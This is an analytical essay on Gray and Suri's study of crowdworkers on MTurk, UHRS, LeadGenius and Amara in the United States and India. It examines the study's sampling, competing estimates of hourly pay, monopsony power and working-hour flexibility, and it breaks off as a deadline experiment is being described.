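# Gray and Suri's Study of Crowdworkers in the United States and India

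## How the study was done and whom it reached

Crowdwork is paid work that a company splits into tasks and offers online to many people, through an open call or a managed pool. From 2013, the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both of Microsoft Research, studied crowdworkers in the United States and India. Their team surveyed workers on four online platforms, interviewed them, watched them work at home and posted large online tasks. The results appeared in a series of papers and a 2019 book for general readers, *Ghost Work: How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass*.

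Gray and Suri (2019) coined the term "ghost work" for paid human work that sits behind services that look automated, in conditions where the worker is ignored or devalued. They hold that on-demand work is neither good nor bad in itself, and that it becomes ghost work when nobody defines it and customers cannot see it. But they use the term loosely for all four platforms, including two that they praise, so "crowdwork" is the safer word for what they studied.

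Gray and Suri began the project after finding that the people who hired crowdworkers knew little about them. When Gray asked, the answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?" Suri had run behavioural experiments on such platforms for years and knew hardly more, because the software kept the workers out of sight. The two wanted to learn who the workers were, why they did the work and how they made it pay. They say that in 2013 only economists, computer scientists and businesspeople were discussing this labour market, and that they cared mainly about efficiency. That is a little unfair to others who were studying it. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, a 2016 conference paper by Gray, Ali and colleagues, describes the project's methods in detail and cites earlier work on the workers' side of the market, including Lilly Irani and Six Silberman's 2013 study of worker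 invisibility.

### One task, from posting to payment

Suppose users of a dating site flag a photograph, and the site's filter cannot determine whether it is obscene. The site becomes a requester, the person or company that posts a task and decides whether to accept and pay for the result. Its software posts the task through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that requesters' programs use to post tasks, collect answers and pay workers. The platform lists the task with its price. A worker finds the task in the listings, takes it, looks at the picture, and selects and submits an answer. The platform passes on the payment only if the requester accepts the answer, so a worker whose answer is rejected earns nothing.

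Requesters and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) could see little about each other. MTurk called its tasks HITs, for "human intelligence tasks". Requesters saw a worker's ID, a string of letters and digits, but not the worker's name, age, sex or location. They could also see the worker's approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Even a rate in the low nineties shut a worker out of most tasks. Workers had no such record of requesters. According to EAAMO's *Online Labor Markets II* (2017), the notes of a seminar at which Suri was guest speaker, requesters could reject work without giving a reason, sometimes keep it anyway, block the worker from later tasks, or report the worker to Amazon, which could suspend the account.

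### The four platforms

MTurk was a public marketplace for small online tasks, from tagging images to answering marketing surveys, that often paid a few cents each. Amazon launched it in 2005 and has said its workforce numbered more than 500,000, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). According to the seminar notes, only about 10,000 workers were active in a month, and about half of them turned over in six months.

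The Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is Microsoft's internal task marketplace. Its tasks, such as judging search results and sorting adult content, resemble those on MTurk, but outside vendors recruit and manage the workers.

LeadGenius, formerly MobileWorks, is a commercial start-up with social aims. It does sales research for other businesses, and its workers look up companies, contacts and decision-makers.

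Amara is a non-profit site where volunteers and paid workers caption and translate videos, most notably TED talks. Gray and Suri report in *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* that its paid team had grown from roughly 200 members to more than 3,000 by 2019, though only about 350 people earned money there in an average month.

The team chose four platforms that differed in how they treated contact between workers. MTurk and UHRS left workers to themselves, while LeadGenius and Amara built contact into the job. In the book, Gray and Suri add that MTurk set the norms for later platforms and that UHRS represents the internal marketplaces that, they say, every large technology company keeps. They conclude that their observations "hold broadly across the on-demand economy". Four hand-picked cases cannot support so broad a claim. A pattern found on all four is unlikely to be a quirk of one company, but all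 four offer information work done at a keyboard. None covers ride-hailing, food delivery or the larger freelance contracts on sites such as Upwork, all of which Gray and Suri count as on-demand work.

Amazon stopped taking new MTurk customers in July 2026 and closed the marketplace on 30 September, a date that Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms. The company gave no specific reason. Its notice, which The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) quoted in August, mentioned only a regular assessment of its services. Gray and Suri's descriptions of UHRS, LeadGenius and Amara date from 2019 or earlier and don't show how those three operate in late 2026.

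### Surveys, home visits and online tasks

The survey ran from July 2013 to July 2014, and Gray and Suri's team paid everyone who took it. It covered basic demographics, income, language and computer skills, the effort of finding tasks, and reasons for doing the work. Some MTurk workers specialise in surveys and others never take them, so the usual method of posting a questionnaire as a task draws too heavily on the specialists. The team therefore posted its survey but also embedded it in two other kinds of work, labelling images and sorting emails. For example, a worker who had sorted ten emails saw a link offering a bonus for answering the questionnaire.

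Because vendors managed the UHRS workforce, the team had no way to pay UHRS workers a bonus for an attached task. LeadGenius and Amara assigned work centrally, so the team relied on those platforms' owners to send workers the link by email and in newsletters. The team promised in the invitations that participation was confidential and that it would share nothing with platform managers.

Fieldwork in India lasted eighteen months, from September 2013 to March 2015. Two India-based researchers, Syed Shoaib Ali and Deepti Kulkarni, were there throughout, and Gray joined them for six months in total. They worked mainly in Hyderabad, Bangalore, Chennai, parts of Kerala, and Delhi. Interviews took one to three hours, usually in a home, a café or a park. Participants received a cash gift worth about $15 for the first interview, since they could have spent the time earning. Interviewers asked all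 participants open-ended questions about how they had found the platform, what the tasks were like, how they shared information, and what they hoped to do next.

In most cases the researchers also visited the worker's home and asked for a demonstration. One student in Chennai had a tattered sheet of keyboard shortcuts, handwritten for him by a friend, on the wall beside his desk. The researchers would probably have missed this detail with a questionnaire. They also spent an average of 40 hours a week with a core group of 40 participants, both at the screen and at cricket grounds, bazaars, mosques and temples.

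Gray and colleagues argue for mixing methods because each makes up for a weakness in another. Fieldwork can uncover something unexpected but cannot show how common it is. Surveys and large online tasks can measure that, provided researchers know what to look for. Their main example is cooperation among workers, and they write that they would never have thought to measure it if interviewees had not described it so routinely. They then looked for it in the survey answers and in the location task, in which 4,856 MTurk workers marked where they were and said how they had found the task.

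The team opened the survey two months before the first interview and used it to recruit interviewees, so they can't have designed it from the start to test what the interviews found. The location task is more likely to have been designed for that purpose, since it began in spring 2014, after months of fieldwork. Every interviewee also completed a survey, which allowed the team to compare each person's survey answers with what they said in the interview. But this means the two bodies of evidence overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of workers would be.

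### How many people, and who they were

The reported totals differ between publications. The 2016 paper draws on 1,364 completed surveys from India and the United States and 118 interviews, all in India. The team had also done fieldwork in the United States but had not finished analysing it. The book gives a survey total of 1,729, and in it Gray and Suri also refer to more than 200 interviews and "tens of thousands" of survey responses.

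| | MTurk | UHRS | LeadGenius | Amara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, 2016 (Gray and colleagues) | 451 | 684 | 188 | 168 |
| Interviews in India, 2016 (Gray and colleagues) | 62 | 33 | 21 | 2 |
| Aged 18 to 37, 2019 (Gray and Suri) | 76.9% | nearly 80% | 84.5% | no figure |
| Bachelor's degree or higher, 2019 (Gray and Suri) | almost 70% | more than 85% | about 70% | no figure |
| Sex, 2019 (Gray and Suri) | no figure | more than 70% male | 49% female | no figure |

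The survey counts by platform add up to 1,491, which is 127 more than the number of surveys, because some people used more than one of the four platforms. The book's extra 365 surveys may well include people of other nationalities, since the 2016 paper counted only residents of two countries, whereas the book compares American workers with everyone outside the United States. Later surveys could also explain some of the difference.

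Gray and Suri use the phrase "tens of thousands" in the book's introduction without specifying what it counts. It cannot mean completed questionnaires of the same kind. It may refer to individual answers, since a dozen questions put to 1,729 people yield more than 20,000. Or it may include the large online tasks and a national survey that they ran with the Pew Research Center in 2016. For the findings about workers' backgrounds and motives, the relevant number is 1,729.

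The interviews are harder to divide by country. Subtracting 118 from "more than 200" leaves more than 80, but some of those could be later interviews in India, so we can't tell how many were with Americans. The introduction doesn't break the interviews down by country or platform, though the book's methods appendix (pages 214 to 218) might. The 2016 paper documents only the Indian fieldwork. It argues that the results extend to Americans, citing the survey, which showed more similarities than differences between the two workforces, and other researchers' studies of American forums.

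The surveys and interviews also drew on different mixes of platforms. Half of the 2016 survey respondents used Microsoft's UHRS, while just over half of the interviewees came from Amazon's MTurk. Percentages that pool the four platforms are therefore weighted towards Microsoft's workforce, and the life stories towards Amazon's.

The respondents were young and highly educated. UHRS had the largest share of graduates and was heavily male. LeadGenius was close to evenly split between men and women worldwide, though men outnumbered women in its Indian sample. A separate survey, which UCLA Anderson Review summarises, found a broadly similar picture. More than half of its participants had a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds were men. The United States, India and the rest of the world each accounted for about a third. However, its researchers sought people active on several platforms and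 did not aim for a representative sample, so it cannot confirm Gray and Suri's exact shares.

### Whom the sample missed

Everyone who answered the survey chose to. Embedding it in other tasks was a sensible way to address one kind of self-selection on one platform, but it did not address another. A task that stays up for several days is much more likely to reach someone who works forty hours a week than someone who works two. Gray and Suri describe a workforce in which a small core does most of the work, while the majority experiment and often leave after a job or two. A survey of whoever is online will therefore overrepresent that core. The team did reach some who gave up, such as Justin, an American father who lasted no more than a month on MTurk, but the percentages are still more representative of the people who stayed than of all those who signed up.

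Language narrowed the sample further, because the surveys and the Indian interviews in the 2016 paper were all in English. This may have excluded few active workers on MTurk, where many tasks required English. It matters more on UHRS, where some tasks involved Hindi, and on Amara, where the work is translation. Gray and colleagues note that workers with weaker English benefit less from discussion boards. Those workers were also the least likely to answer an English questionnaire or volunteer for an English interview. The Indian researchers' fluency in participants' first languages must have helped during interviews, but it could not add people who never replied to the sample.

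The project's best-known finding is that workers cooperate, but the way interviewees were recruited makes cooperation look more common than it is. Some answered the invitation at the end of the survey, while others came through fellow workers or contacts on workers' forums and so already had ties to other workers. Readers cannot correct for this because the paper does not give the number who came by each route. The interviews are therefore poor evidence of how many workers cooperate, though they are good evidence of how workers do it.

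The choice of field sites raises a smaller doubt. The team says it followed leads from the surveys and the location task. The caption to the resulting map in Ghost Work (2019) gives counts of MTurk workers for three Indian cities: 265 in Coimbatore, 46 in Hyderabad and 17 in New Delhi. Yet the 2016 paper names Hyderabad and Delhi among its main sites, but not Coimbatore. This may be because fieldwork started before the location task and also covered UHRS and LeadGenius workers, whom an MTurk map would not show. The book does portray a woman from Coimbatore. But the big-city workers who dominate the 2016 paper may not have been typical of Indian MTurk workers.

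The owners of LeadGenius and Amara controlled the invitation, which went out in newsletters to current workers, so those who had left unhappy would not have seen it. The promise of confidentiality should have made those who did receive it more candid, though a wary worker could ignore the email. This weakens the comparison between the two supportive platforms and the two hands-off ones, because the team recruited the two groups in different ways. Two interviews are too few to support any general statement about Amara in India.

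To protect workers' privacy, the team let interviewees choose their own pseudonyms and shifted every reported location by a small random distance before showing it on a map. For accuracy, interviewers shared a protocol, and the co-authors reviewed the field material together, compared it with the quantitative data, and took their categories of cooperation from participants' own descriptions. The team recorded 72 of the 118 participants; recording was not always feasible, particularly in loud cafés. These accuracy measures reduce the risk that one researcher misread what people said, but they don't affect who took part in the study.

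Gray and Suri worked for Microsoft, which built UHRS and used its workers. They disclosed this affiliation, and it gave them access, since outsiders would have struggled to survey 684 people on an internal platform. It could also have biased the results, because a worker who depends on Microsoft's tasks may hesitate to complain to Microsoft's researchers. The 2016 paper describes the promise made to LeadGenius and Amara workers about their managers, but it mentions no equivalent for UHRS and its vendors.

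Gray and Suri might also have gone easy on Microsoft, but the published work is fairly reassuring on this. In the reader's guide they retell the story of Microsoft's "permatemps", temporary staff who did virtually the same work as permanent employees, sued for the same benefits and received a $97 million settlement in 2000. Microsoft lists the book among its research items, and the description says that crowdworkers usually earn less than the legal minimum for traditional work. One passage in the 2016 paper is kinder to the company. It suggests that keeping UHRS workers apart under separate vendors may have an "upside", because vendors could provide mentoring and a shared identity, but it offers no evidence that vendors did so. An independent repetition of the study would be a better test than judging the authors' tone, but that is now difficult because UHRS is Microsoft's internal system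 and MTurk, the public marketplace among the four, has closed.

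## What the work paid and who set the price

When a platform pays by the task, hourly pay has to be calculated by dividing the money a worker receives by all the time they spend working, including time spent searching for tasks, reading instructions and doing tasks that the requester later rejects.

Much of the difference between published estimates of pay on MTurk comes from what each study counted. In an invented example, a worker does 100 tasks at $0.10 each and the requester rejects five of them, so the worker receives $9.50. The tasks take 90 minutes and finding them takes another 30, which makes $4.75 an hour. Counting the full $10 and only the 90 minutes would give $6.67. The published estimates differ by even more than this.

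Joan, one of two workers whose earnings the book details, lives in Houston with her 81-year-old mother and makes about $40 from MTurk in an average ten-hour day. That is $4 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. She had years of experience by then, and some of her best-paid work was sorting photographs that users had flagged as offensive. Her earnings are hard to reconcile with Gray and Suri's later claim that experienced workers can earn hourly wages comparable to those of an ordinary service job.

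Kumuda, a 34-year-old mother of two in Chennai, India, earned nearly 25,000 rupees a month, or about $350. Her husband and in-laws doubted that she could make real money on MTurk until her income passed her husband's earnings as a repairman. The book does not give her hours, but if she worked 40 a week, she made about $2 an hour. She also taught at a computer centre and gave lessons in spoken Hindi, and it is unclear whether the 25,000 rupees includes that income.

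Joan earned far more in dollars, since 22 of her ten-hour days would bring in $880. But Kumuda earned more than her husband and, by Gray and Suri's account, more than anyone else in her town, while Joan earned little more than half the legal minimum for a shop job. Dollar figures leave out what the money buys locally and what else the worker could have earned there. They also depend on the exchange rate. The book's conversion implies about 71 rupees to the dollar, but the rate was closer to 60 during the Indian fieldwork, and at that rate Kumuda's pay would have come to more than $400.

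The same problem affects averages. In *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk* (2019), Hara, Milland and colleagues combined work logs with a survey of workers' backgrounds and found that American workers averaged $3.01 an hour and Indian workers $1.41. Legal minimum wages in parts of India were then as low as about $0.28 an hour, so the Indian average was several times the lowest local minimum, while the American average was less than half the federal minimum. That does not make the Indian workers well paid, because most people in Gray and Suri's MTurk sample had degrees and could hope for more than the minimum.

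### Where the "4 percent" comes from

In their reader's guide, Gray and Suri say that only 4 percent of MTurk workers make over $7.25 an hour, and describe them as "skilled, practiced, and lucky". The guide cites a page of the book but no study. The number almost certainly comes from Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017). *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* found that 111 of 2,676 workers, or 4.2 percent, earned more than that. Gray and Suri's survey asked about yearly income, which can't be converted to hourly pay without reliable data on hours worked.

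Hara's team used a browser plugin that workers could install to see what tasks really paid per hour. It logged 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017, most of them from late 2015 onwards. It recorded when the worker accepted each task and when they submitted or returned it. The simplest estimate of hourly pay divides the reward by the time in between, and counts time spent on returned tasks as unpaid work.

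The first estimate can count waiting time as work, because workers often accept several tasks at once so that nobody else can take them. It also leaves out the gaps between tasks. The team therefore made a second estimate that merged overlapping tasks into one session, and a third that also joined tasks less than a minute apart. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour on the first estimate, $2.11 on the second and $1.99 on the third.

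The result of about $2 therefore depends little on the choice of method, but two errors remain. The one-minute limit leaves out longer searches, which makes pay look too high. Returned tasks may make it look too low. They made up 12.8 percent of tasks but almost a third of the recorded hours. The median returned task took 28 seconds and the mean was more than six minutes, so a small number of very long ones must account for most of that time. Some of these may be browser tabs that workers had left open.

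The 4 percent figure is weaker than the $2 figure. Half of the 111 high earners had completed 12 tasks or fewer, compared with a median of about 128 for the whole sample. Many of them had done only a few well-paid tasks, so "skilled" and "practiced" don't describe them accurately. The sample also mixed workers from different countries with no record of who lived where, so the pay of some workers outside the United States was compared with an American minimum wage. Everyone in the sample had chosen to install the plugin, which Hara and colleagues suspect was less useful to the most experienced workers.

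### Why other studies found higher pay

Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) challenge the $2 figure most directly, calling it an outlier in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* All of them worked for CloudResearch, which helps researchers run studies on MTurk, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. Unlike Gray and Suri, they also had a list to sample from.

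The list held 43,274 Americans who had completed at least one task in October or November 2019. Moss's team divided it into four groups by experience and invited people at random from each, so that heavy users would not dominate the sample. A total of 4,094 people answered one of two surveys, in December 2019 and March 2020. Response rates in the first survey ranged from 11 percent among the least experienced to 57 percent among the most experienced. This method gives a much better sample of American MTurk workers than a questionnaire open to anyone online would.

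The survey question about pay was weaker because it was about how much "people can earn" per hour, which could lead workers to report what they earn in a good hour. The median reply was $6.48 and the mean was $10.41. To check the replies, the team analysed 26 million completed tasks in CloudResearch's records. The mean rate rose from $5.48 an hour in the second half of 2015 to $6.85 at the end of 2019. This calculation leaves out the time between tasks and the tasks that workers gave back.

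| Source | Workers and period | What the figure measures | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | All countries, 2014 to 2017 | Median worker, simplest estimate | $1.77 |
| Hara and colleagues | All countries, 2014 to 2017 | Mean task, simplest estimate | $5.66 |
| Hara and colleagues | United States | Average worker | $3.01 |
| Hara and colleagues | India | Average worker | $1.41 |
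| Moss and colleagues | United States, late 2015 | Mean task | $5.48 |
| Moss and colleagues | United States, late 2019 | Mean task | $6.85 |
| Moss and colleagues | United States, December 2019 | Median opinion of what people can earn | $6.48 |

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. The mean task paid $5.66 an hour in Hara's logs and $5.48 in CloudResearch's logs in late 2015, while the $2 figure is what the median worker earned per hour.

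Moss and colleagues defend the mean because a median doesn't reflect the occasional well-paid task. If a worker does nine tasks at $1 and one at $20, they point out, it would be misleading to say that the worker makes $1 a task. They are right about earnings per task, but averaging hourly rates across tasks can also mislead. Suppose a worker spends one minute on a task that pays $0.50 and 59 minutes on one that pays $1. The hourly rates are $30 and about $1, so the average is over $15, but the worker has made $1.50 in the hour. The worker's total pay divided by total time is the right figure for judging whether someone can live on this work.

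Pay also depended on the type of task. CloudResearch's records come from research studies, and in Hara's logs surveys paid a median of $4.88 an hour, while content creation, mostly transcription, paid $1.26. Workers who could fill their day with surveys earned more than those who transcribed receipts, business cards and other material for large requesters.

A survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, falls in between. According to Providence Business News' *Gig workers are the modern proletariat*, the ILO questioned 3,500 workers in 75 countries and found average pay of $4.43 an hour on five platforms, or $3.31 after counting about 20 unpaid minutes for each paid hour. Almost two-thirds of the American MTurk workers made less than $7.25 an hour. That share is well below the 96 percent in Hara's mixed sample and is probably the fairer figure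 for Americans, though it relies on workers' own reports.

None of these studies measured pay on UHRS, the Microsoft platform where half of Gray and Suri's 2016 survey respondents worked, so the averages don't show what workers earned there.

### Nonpayment and the 20 million

Gray and Suri also report that 30 percent of people doing ghost work had gone unpaid for work they performed. The figure comes from the national survey they ran with the Pew Research Center. In the book's introduction, they use Pew's 2016 results to estimate that around 20 million Americans were "involved in ghost work".

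Their reader's guide describes those 20 million differently, as people who had earned money doing tasks "either offline or on", so the survey included gigs unrelated to labelling images or judging search results. The guide also gives the share of working-age adults first as 8 percent and then as about 12 percent. The two percentages probably have different bases, since 20 million is 8 percent of roughly 250 million, about the number of all American adults.

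Pew's total of 20 million is much too high for the kind of work that Gray and Suri studied. Moss and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 100,000 Americans completed tasks on MTurk each year, or 0.5% of Pew's total. Other platforms would have to add a great many workers to reach 20 million. Even for gig work in the broad sense, the book quotes lower estimates, from 1.25 million to 10.73 million people.

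The 30 percent has the same problem, because some of those unpaid workers may have done offline jobs. It is also the share of people who had ever gone unpaid, not the share of work that went unpaid. Many workers can have gone unpaid at least once even when requesters reject few tasks. In Hara's logs, requesters rejected only 0.6 percent of the tasks whose outcome was known, though the outcome was known for fewer than a third of tasks. If rejections fell at random at that rate, a worker who had done 128 tasks would have a 54 percent chance of at least one rejection.

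Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may return tasks they are unsure about to protect their approval rates. If so, some of the unpaid work that results from the risk of rejection appears in the logs as returned tasks.

### Why requesters could set the price

In *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015) argue that requesters had the power to underpay. Low pay therefore need not mean that the tasks were worth little. Researchers had noticed that paying more on MTurk did not bring better work. Kingsley and colleagues attribute this to the design of the market, whereas some researchers had blamed the quality of the workers.

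MTurk gave workers no record of how requesters behaved, so workers had to find out from forums or from Turkopticon, a browser add-on they used to rate requesters. Gray and Suri argue that the time spent on this was recruitment work, which the platform had shifted from the employer to the worker. Someone who takes an ordinary job does this work once and then earns a salary for years, but MTurk workers had to start again with every batch of tasks.

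Requesters set a fixed price for each task before anyone took it, and the site offered no way to bargain. Workers could accept the price, keep looking or leave. At ten cents a task, someone who works twice as fast earns twice as much per hour, but working more carefully earns nothing extra. Kingsley and colleagues are therefore only half right that a fixed price cannot reward a more productive worker.

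Their best-known evidence is a count of the tasks on the site on one day, 8 August 2014. Ten percent of requesters had posted about 98 to 99 percent of the tasks. The reader's guide repeats this as a general fact about MTurk and concludes that such markets are "extremely concentrated".

The count doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only one day and measures tasks, when money or hours would be more informative. One listing that day held 39,588 tasks, which would outweigh hundreds of longer and better-paid surveys. The top ten percent may also include many separate companies. If 500 requesters were active (an invented number), 50 of them would be in that group, and 50 employers can compete hard for workers. Kingsley and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their case. They cannot show that requesters systematically paid less than a worker's output was worth, so they cannot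 conclude that posted prices caused market power.

### A test of market power

Suri then worked with three economists and data researchers from outside the original project on a more direct test for monopsony power, which is an employer's ability to pay less without losing many workers. They measured the elasticity of labour supply, *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of workers rises when one requester raises pay by 1 percent.

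The link between *e* and pay follows from what a profit-seeking requester would do. Let *p* be the value of one more worker's output (the marginal product) and *w* the pay. The requester keeps *p* − *w* on each worker. A small rise in pay attracts more workers, each of whom brings in *p* − *w*, but the requester must also pay the increase to everyone who would have come anyway. Profit is highest where the gain and the cost balance, and there

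*w* = *p* × *e* / (1 + *e*).

Suppose the work is worth $1 to the requester. The formula gives pay of 50 cents if *e* is 1 and about 91 cents if *e* is 10. As *e* increases, pay approaches the full dollar.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated *e* in two ways. They applied machine learning to a large set of MTurk listings to compare tasks that were alike except in pay. They also reanalysed five earlier experiments in which researchers had varied the pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1. At that value, the formula gives pay of 9 cents for work worth a dollar.

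Suresh Naidu, one of the four, gave an example in a 2018 interview with Good Authority, *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't*. In a competitive market, he said, a 10 percent rise in pay might double or triple the number of workers who took the job, but on MTurk it brought only 1.4 percent more. That corresponds to an *e* of 0.14, which is slightly above the rounded figure in the published abstract and would put pay at 12 cents.

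Naidu gave three possible reasons: a few requesters posted most of the tasks, the site's search made better-paid work hard to find, and people preferred some kinds of task to others. Naidu also conceded that concentration alone "isn't a great metric" of market power. The 2015 concentration figure is therefore the weakest part of the case. The complaint about search is stronger, because workers cannot respond to better pay they never see.

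The experiments make the low elasticity convincing, since random variation in pay rules out the possibility that better-paid tasks were also harder or duller. The 9 cents is what a requester would pay after working out *e* and taking full advantage of it, but nobody observed requesters doing that across the market, and some clearly did not. Moss and colleagues suggest that pay on MTurk rose partly because academics changed their minds about what pay was decent. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the field, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), two of whom worked on the test, warn that it is difficult to infer underpayment from an elasticity, or an elasticity from underpayment, because employers set wages in such different ways. The test shows that requesters could have paid much less than the work was worth, but not how much less they actually paid.

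### When workers keep more of the gain

Research on other online work offers contrary evidence. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) estimate that workers on platforms for short-term remote jobs kept a substantial share of the surplus, the total gain to workers and employers from a deal. They kept this share even though job seekers far outnumber jobs on these platforms, which would be expected to push pay down to the least workers could accept. The estimates of employers' demand imply that wages included large mark-ups over workers' costs, and a survey supported the result.

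The explanation is that employers on these platforms find it hard to search through candidates, who differ from one another, so an employer who has found a suitable person cannot easily replace them with a cheaper one. On MTurk, by contrast, any qualified worker would do for most tasks, and it was mainly the workers who found searching difficult. In both markets, poor information weakened competition, which hurt the side that had to search.

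Dube and colleagues measured how workers responded to a requester's price, while Stanton and Thomas measured how the gain was divided. A large share of the gain can still be a small wage if the worker had few other ways to earn. Low elasticity implies that many MTurk workers would have done the same task for less, so they too received some of the gain. That does little to make up for earning $2 an hour, but it helps to explain why 60 percent of the Americans in Moss's survey were satisfied with what they earned on MTurk while 65 percent said that they were underpaid.

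Differences in platform and measure could therefore plausibly explain all of the conflict between the two results, but neither study tested its method on the other's market. Even so, the MTurk finding can't be generalized to all on-demand work. Gray and Suri count large freelance contracts as on-demand work, and for those contracts the claim that employers hold nearly all the power over pay looks wrong. Even on the four platforms they studied, anonymous requesters did not always set the price, since LeadGenius set a minimum wage for its workers.

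## Working hours, flexibility and reasons for doing the work

Platforms advertise crowdwork as something people can do whenever they like, which might make low pay easier to accept. Flexibility can mean being free to decide whether to work, to choose one's hours, or to control one's time within a task after accepting it. MTurk left the first decision almost entirely to workers, who had no set shifts and could stay away for weeks and come back. They had much less control over their hours or their time within a task.

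Requesters decided when tasks appeared. Many were American companies that posted during US business hours, and 9 a.m. in New York is early evening in India. Rajee, a mother of two in Coimbatore, worked on MTurk late at night while her family slept. Tasks could also be scarce. Kala, who had an engineering degree and worked from her bedroom in Bangalore, usually couldn't find more than 15 hours of work a week on UHRS.

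Requesters on MTurk set a time limit for each task. A worker who ran over got no pay and might not be able to take the task again. Yin, Suri and Gray write in *Running Out of Time* (2018) that they had heard requesters often doubled or tripled their own estimate of how long a task would take, or kept the site's one-hour default. A tight limit leaves no time to answer the phone or check on a child. The researchers call the freedom to decide when to work on an accepted task "in-task flexibility".

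### Three groups of workers and the 80/20 claim

Gray and Suri sort workers into three groups. Experimentalists try a platform and soon leave. Regulars keep coming back, but only for a few hours around classes, family or another job. Always-on workers do crowdwork full time.

Justin, an experimentalist, was a stay-at-home father who worked on MTurk around his sons' preschool and naps. One job involved labelling pictures of "camelback couches", and he spent a long time looking up such terms. He was free to quit and did so within a month, calling the site "exploitative".

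Working long hours doesn't necessarily mean that someone depends on the income. Lakshya was a mechanical engineer in Delhi until a road accident paralysed him from the waist down. He looked for work for at least a year, was repeatedly rejected, and turned to UHRS, where nobody could see his disability. In the month before his interview he worked almost 200 hours at more than 150 tasks an hour, or roughly 30,000 tasks. He lived with his family in a lavishly furnished house and said he worked to keep his mind active. Joan worked her ten-hour days on MTurk because she had bills to pay.

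Gray and Suri say that about 20 percent of workers do 80 percent of the work and that the percentages vary by platform. Gray told The Verge in 2019 that always-on workers made up 10 to 15 percent. The reader's guide has a separate figure only for Amara, where 10 to 20 percent of affiliated people do 80 to 90 percent of the work. If "affiliated" means the paid team of more than 3,000, the 350 who earn money in an average month are about 12 percent of it, so the Amara figure may mostly reflect how many members are inactive in a given month.

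How work on MTurk is split also depends on which workers are counted. About 2 percent of the workers Amazon claimed were active in a month, and they did all of that month's work. Active workers in Hara's logs did about 1,400 tasks each on average, but the median was 128, so a minority did most of the tasks. Hours were probably spread more evenly. Of 1,079 workers in one of Yin and colleagues' experiments, 377 had spent up to 10 hours on MTurk in the previous week, 425 had spent 11 to 30, and 277 had spent more than 30. If those groups averaged 5, 20 and 40 hours, the busiest quarter worked about half the total hours.

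After a 90-day trial, LeadGenius workers had to stay connected to their teams for at least 20 hours a week. If everyone followed this rule, 20 percent of the workers could not have done 80 percent of the hours. Even if all the others worked only the minimum, each of the busiest workers would have needed to work 320 hours a week, and a week has only 168. On UHRS, Lakshya's and Kala's hours differed widely, but two people's hours aren't enough to calculate what share of the work the busiest people did. The 80/20 claim is best read as a rule of thumb for a real imbalance.

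### Choosing hours when work is scarce

In *Flexibility in the Gig Economy* (2018), Lehdonvirta attributes much of the limit on workers' choice of hours to how much work is available and how much they depend on it. When tasks are scarce, workers with other income can ignore one that appears at midnight, but those who need the money have to be there to take it, even though nobody has ordered them to.

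The argument rests mainly on 30 interviews from 2012 and 2013, ten on each of three platforms. Some American MTurk workers used software that sounded an alarm when a good task appeared, and one had left the shower midway to claim a task. At LeadGenius, then called MobileWorks, software assigned the tasks. When work there was slow, a man in the Philippines who had quit his job to rely on the platform stayed online almost 20 hours a day and slept in front of his computer. CloudFactory, in Nepal, set each worker a weekly earnings target, typically 600 rupees, and a cap, typically 1,500 rupees, so that there was some work for everyone. Its workers had less formal freedom but did not need to be constantly on call.

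The cap may not be the whole explanation. Most of the CloudFactory interviewees were students whose parents supported them, so by Lehdonvirta's own reasoning they would have had more control over their hours anyway. But financial need doesn't explain all of the overwork on MTurk. One 40-year-old who did not depend on the income worked far longer than she intended "about 95 percent of the time". Lehdonvirta explains this by arguing that fixed hours help people to stop working as well as to start.

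LeadGenius later combined its weekly minimum with shifts, and gave workers who were consistently on time an 8 percent raise. This made hours more predictable but less flexible, as in ordinary jobs. Lalitha, a mother of two in Hyderabad who had left a call centre after marrying, turned down a promotion at LeadGenius because it required night and weekend shifts.

Lascău, Brumby and colleagues (2024), in *Sometimes It's Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train*, measured how well workers could keep to their own plans. Eighteen Americans who earned most of their income from crowdwork marked the hours they intended to work, then kept a diary for a day in ten-minute steps. On average they planned to work 8 hours 17 minutes and worked 6 hours 13 minutes. They started and finished at about the times they had planned, but worked in six stretches instead of three, averaging 1 hour 24 minutes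 each instead of 3 hours 22 minutes. Waiting and searching took up 22 percent of the time worked, so paid tasks filled less than five of the eight hours they had set aside.

The team also analysed 90-minute screen recordings from 12 workers. They slowed down when tasks were scarce, watching television or browsing while they checked for new ones, and skipped breaks when tasks were plentiful. Both samples are small, and the diary covers one day per person. It also includes only people who relied on crowdwork, so it offers little evidence about regulars with other income. Even so, it quantifies a constraint that Lehdonvirta's interviewees described, which is that workers could choose when to be available but not when they would have work.

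### What control within a task is worth

Yin and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on MTurk to measure the effects of in-task flexibility and how much workers value it. Workers read customer reviews of car products and marked each one as positive or negative, which took less than 30 seconds per review on average. In the first experiment, 1,999 people signed up and 1,379 accepted at least one of the 100 reviews offered at five cents each. The team randomly assigned each person a deadline of one minute, one hour or one day per review, and told roughly half of them how long a review usually took.

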